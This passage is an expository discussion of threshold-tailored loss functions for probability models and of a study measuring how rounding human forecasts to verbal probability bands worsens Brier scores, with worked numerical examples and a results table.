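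Tailoring can also make the loss harder to minimize. With a logistic link, the Beta losses are convex only if α and β both lie between −1 and 0. A Beta weight that peaks at a threshold needs larger values, so the fitting algorithm may stop at a poor solution. Buja and colleagues argue that the danger is limited if the forecasts are less extreme than the true probabilities, too high below the threshold and too low above it. Shrinking every coefficient except the intercept encourages such forecasts. Alternatively, using the canonical link keeps the loss convex.

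Buja and colleagues expect flexible models to gain less from tailoring the loss to one threshold, because a model that can fit the true probabilities everywhere can already fit them there. The evidence is mixed. Tailoring made little difference in Sharma's simulations, even with a linear model of the wrong shape, but it helped in the breast cancer comparison by Flores and colleagues, which used XGBoost, a very flexible model.

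Decision trees are flexible too, but Buja and colleagues found tailoring useful for them when only extreme probabilities matter. A tree-growing algorithm chooses each split by how much it lowers the value of a scoring rule's minimum-risk curve. The Brier score gives the criterion q(1−q), the Gini index, where q is the share of positive cases in a group. Weighting higher thresholds more heavily gives the criterion q(1−q^α), with α above 1.

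Suppose a group of 100 cases has 50 positives, and the algorithm can split it in two ways:

- into 20 cases that are all positive and 80 of which 30 are positive;
- into two groups of 50, one with a positive share of 75% and the other with 25%.

Both splits lower the Gini index by 0.0625. With α = 9, the first split lowers the tailored criterion by 0.199 and the second by 0.027, so the tailored tree separates the nearly certain cases first. Repeating this gives a lopsided tree that splits off one high-risk group after another. Buja and colleagues regard such trees as unusually easy to interpret.

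### When the model is right

If the model does have the right shape, concentrating on one threshold wastes data, because cases far from the threshold also carry information about the coefficients and therefore about the boundary. Buja and colleagues describe the log loss as the efficient choice in this situation, and their formula for the variance of the estimates gives a rough idea of how much precision is lost by concentrating on one threshold.

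Suppose a feature takes the integer values from −3 to 3 equally often, the true log-odds equal the feature, and the modeller knows everything except the slope. Estimating the slope equally precisely then takes about 3.4 times as many cases with a Beta loss with α = 6 and β = 24, whose average threshold is 0.2, as with the log loss. This Beta loss puts almost all its weight on the cases at −1 and −2, where the true probabilities are 27% and 12%.

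Tailoring therefore trades bias for variance. It improves results when the error from a badly shaped model is larger than the error from using less of the data. With a small sample, it may not help even if the model is somewhat wrong. Cross-validation can help with the choice. Buja and colleagues suggest using it to decide how sharply to peak the weight, with the threshold loss as the criterion. The log loss belongs to the Beta family, so it can be one of the candidates.

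### What forecasters lose by rounding

Human forecasters make a similar choice when they report a probability as one of a few bands. Intelligence analysts often do this because they think finer distinctions about world politics are meaningless. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this view with 888,328 forecasts from a tournament held between 2011 and 2015. In it, 1,832 people gave numerical probabilities for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

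Friedman and colleagues rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its band and measured how much the Brier score rose. A scale with two bands corresponds to phrases like "we judge that", one with three to low, moderate and high confidence, and one with seven to the official vocabulary of US intelligence. The table gives the average percentage increase for each question. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in each year.

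| Bands | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 equal | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562% |
| 3 equal | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236% |
| 7 equal | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| 7 unequal (official since 2015) | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |

As expected mathematically, the losses fall quickly as bands are added. If forecasts are calibrated and evenly spread, rounding them to B equal bands raises the expected Brier score by 1/(12B²). That is 0.021 for two bands, 0.009 for three and 0.002 for seven, compared with an average score of 0.153 for all forecasters.

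The percentage increases for superforecasters are huge partly because their scores were already very low, and a few questions with tiny scores dominate the averages. The median increases were 142% for two bands, 55% for three and 10% for seven equal bands. But rounding still worsens their scores. With two bands, a 2% forecast becomes 25%, and if the event doesn't happen, the Brier loss rises from 0.0004 to 0.0625.

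Where the boundaries lie can matter more than how many there are. The official vocabulary also has seven bands, but the end bands are narrow, covering probabilities up to 5% and from 95%. Using these bands instead of seven equal ones cut the superforecasters' average loss from 40.4% to 6.1%. Much of their skill lay in telling very unlikely events from merely unlikely ones. When Friedman and colleagues examined the seven equal bands separately, they found that rounding raised the superforecasters' score by 86% on average in the two outermost bands and by less than 2% in the middle one.

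Rounding the most extreme forecasts sometimes helped ordinary forecasters. In the outermost bands, it improved the median Brier score by 0.5% and the median log score by 7.5%. These people were too often nearly certain and wrong, and rounding 99% down to 93% protected them from the worst penalties. A coarse target can thus crudely correct overconfidence, although recalibrating the forecasts would also correct it and lose less information.

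The study measures how much readers lose from bands when their thresholds could be anywhere, because the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. A reader whose threshold is a boundary between two bands loses nothing, but a reader with a threshold of 5% may lose a great deal if there are three equal bands. The forecasters gave numbers, which Friedman and colleagues rounded afterwards. People who know they only have to choose a band might think about the question differently, and it is unclear from the data whether they would do better or worse. The forecasters had already rounded a little themselves, since about three quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five percentage points.

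### Changing thresholds and combining forecasts

A reader's threshold may also change after the forecast. If a new drug has fewer side effects, the threshold for prescribing it might fall from 20% to 10%. A hospital that has only a classifier for 20% must then train a new one, and may no longer have the data to do so. With a logistic model, it would only need to change the cut-off.

Bands are even worse for combining information. Suppose a classifier reports only that a patient's risk is below 20%, and a new test then comes back positive. If that result is four times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones, whatever their other features, it multiplies the odds of disease by four. A risk of 2% becomes about 8%, and a risk of 19% becomes about 48%. With a treatment threshold of 20%, the doctor should treat the patient only if the original risk was 19%, but the classifier reports the same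 band in both cases.

Pooling several people's forecasts raises the same difficulty. The team whose data Friedman and colleagues used won its tournament by averaging many forecasts, giving more weight to people with a good record, and then moving the result towards 0 or 1. The last step makes sense when each forecaster has only part of the evidence, since several people who independently arrive at 70% may together justify a higher figure. This step requires the exact probabilities, because forecasters who all report "above 50%" could mean 55% or 95%.
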